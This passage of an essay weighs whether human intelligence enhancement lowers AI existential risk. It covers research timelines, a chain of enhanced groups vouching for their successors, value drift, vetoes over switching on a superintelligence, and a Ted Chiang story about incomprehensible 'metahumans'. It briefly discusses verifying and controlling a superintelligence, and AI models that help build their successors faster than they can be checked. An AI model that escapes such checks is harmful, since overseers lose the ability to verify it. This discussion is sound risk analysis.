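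The blogger tsvibt opens the first list, in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, by deferring to Yudkowsky, who favours enhancement. He then asks, as a thought experiment, whether making people less intelligent would reduce the risk. He thinks it wouldn't, and since it would be quite a coincidence if the present level were exactly the best one, more intelligence would probably help. But the answer to his question isn't obvious, because much less intelligent people couldn't build AGI at all.

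His other reasons are stronger. Good outcomes usually need more ideas than bad ones, just as operating on a patient takes more knowledge than injuring one. If AGI allows only one attempt, people have to think harder beforehand because they can't learn by trial and error. A society with millions of geniuses curing diseases would also have less reason to gamble on AGI. AI researchers might see the danger for themselves if they were more intelligent, and if most of the cleverest people opposed AGI, its developers would find it harder to dismiss the opposition. A commenter on the second list doubts this, because millions of people already have IQs above 145 and almost none of them work on the problem.

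The second list depends largely on which activities intelligence speeds up most. AI research offers many separate experiments with quick results. Alignment research offers fewer, and it needs patience and humility, which IQ tests don't measure. Passing laws mostly takes persuasion and time, so smarter researchers may not speed it up much.

Suppose AGI would take another 30 years of research, making it safe would take 40, and negotiating an effective ban would take 20. The ban would then come ten years before AGI. If enhancement doubled the speed of all research but not of diplomacy, AGI would take 15 years and safety 20, and the ban would come five years after AGI. But if AI research depended mainly on computing power, enhancement might shorten AGI research only from 30 years to 25 while shortening safety research from 40 to 20, so safety would come five years before AGI. Nobody knows which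 set of numbers is closer to the truth, and Benson-Tilsen's two lists include reasons for both.

He also worries that enhancement could make people more capable but no wiser. A three-year-old with an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control would do a lot of damage. This objection applies most to methods that select for IQ, because researchers can measure IQ but have no comparable test for wisdom.

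A long, well-enforced halt to AI development would reduce many of these dangers, because enhanced people couldn't simply join AI companies. Without a halt, enhancement seems about as likely to bring a dangerous machine closer as to help people understand it.

### A ladder of enhanced minds

Enhancement might happen in small steps. Today's researchers could test and vouch for a slightly more capable group, which would do the same for the next. Eventually, one group might understand a superintelligence's reasoning, and everyone else could rely on that group because each group had vouched for the one after it.

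Each group would need to be able to judge the next. It could set problems whose answers it knew and ask for explanations it could follow. It would also need to check whether the new group still cared about the same things, and have enough time to see how its members behaved when they had power. Each group would have to report honestly to the one below. Yudkowsky and Soares propose similar safeguards for enhanced researchers: starting with visibly altruistic people, raising their intelligence slowly, and putting them in institutions with good incentives.

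Small steps would make all of this easier. People with IQs of 130 and 145 already work together without much trouble. But embryo methods would take four generations, or about a century, to go from 145 to Benson-Tilsen's target of 205 in 15-point steps. Repeated selection among cells in a laboratory might cover most of that distance in months, but nobody would have lived at the levels in between, so nobody could vouch for the result.

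If each group had a 95 per cent chance of judging the next correctly, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that all the judgements were right would be 81 per cent after four steps and 60 per cent after ten. *HIA and X-risk part 2* warns that early beneficiaries might form a close community, share the same errors and be slow to criticise each other. If they all had the same blind spot, a mistake could go unnoticed at every step.

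Values could drift without anybody making an obvious mistake. Suppose the first group would switch on a superintelligence only if the chance of disaster were below 1 in 1,000, and each later group accepted a risk 50 per cent higher than the one before. Every group might find the next one's attitude reasonable. After ten steps, the limit would be about 1 in 17. The top group might say that it understood the benefits better, and the first group would have no direct way to tell whether the higher limit came from better understanding or from a change in values.

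The first group could avoid depending entirely on the chain. It could use computer-checked proofs to test the top group's exact claims directly, and support several separate lines of enhanced people who criticised each other. It could also keep a veto over switching on the machine. Like Ines's veto over her module, this veto would become harder to defend if the first group was usually wrong. But for one decision that nobody can undo, some wrong refusals may be acceptable.

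AI companies are already building something like this ladder with machines. Rodriguez explains that each model helps produce the next one sooner, which leaves less time to verify that the new model is safe before it starts helping to build its successor. A human ladder would probably be slow enough for careful checks, but that slowness would also make it fall behind AI unless someone stopped AI development.

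### If only a few people understand

Any genetic method that works before birth would divide people by age. Benson-Tilsen assumes that enhancement would be open to everyone, partly because restricting it would cause conflict. But even if the method were free, people already alive couldn't use it, and some parents would refuse it for their children. For decades, everyone else would depend on a small group of young people to understand the superintelligence's reasoning.

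The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2000) imagined the result in a short story for the journal *Nature*, written as an editorial in a scientific journal that hasn't received a report of original research for 25 years. "Metahumans", whose parents chose to have them treated with a gene therapy as embryos, now make the discoveries and share them from brain to brain. Human journals print translations of this work that even brilliant people find puzzling.

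Human scientists have therefore become interpreters. Some decipher metahuman papers, and experiments have confirmed one of these interpretations, though the papers were already ten years old. Others take metahuman devices apart to learn how they work. The editorial argues that this is worthwhile science and that people might notice uses metahumans overlook.

Nobody in the story is in danger, and everyone has plenty and benefits from metahuman science. People have lost only their understanding, which suggests that they can be safe without it. The loss also affects families. Parents of a metahuman child can either connect the child to metahuman culture and watch the child become incomprehensible to them, or refuse and deprive the child of normal development. Almost no parents choose the therapy any more.

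In the story, the therapy works only before an embryo's brain starts to form, so no adult can become a metahuman. The editorial expresses hope that human scientists will one day find a way to upgrade people's minds gradually, because metahumans might never think to look for one. It ends by noting that the humans who invented the original technology were no smarter than the editorial's readers. That may comfort them, but it also means that people understood enough to create minds they couldn't follow, which is the worry about AI.

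Unequal understanding can be acceptable, as it is when people rely on experts. Most people who take a cancer drug couldn't explain how it works. But they can ask another doctor, who may have trained elsewhere and has no reason to hide a colleague's mistake. Courts can punish negligence, and statisticians can study other patients' results. A patient with enough time could also study medicine, or ask a relative who has studied it.

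A few enhanced interpreters would have to work under similar conditions to deserve similar trust. The public could still compare their predictions with what happened and punish them for lying. But if they had all grown up in the same programme, a second opinion from another of them would be worth much less, and no adult could join them to check their claims. So modestly enhancing many adults might be more useful to the public than producing a hundred geniuses.

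How much everyone else needs to understand depends on the decision. If the interpreters are confirming that a bridge will stand, their competence and honesty may be enough. If a superintelligence recommends a new constitution, citizens also have to decide whether they want to live under it. They could do that without following all the machine's reasoning, but they would need to know what the constitution would change, who would lose from it and how they could reverse it. The interpreters would therefore need to be able to explain those things to them, as well as understand the plan themselves.
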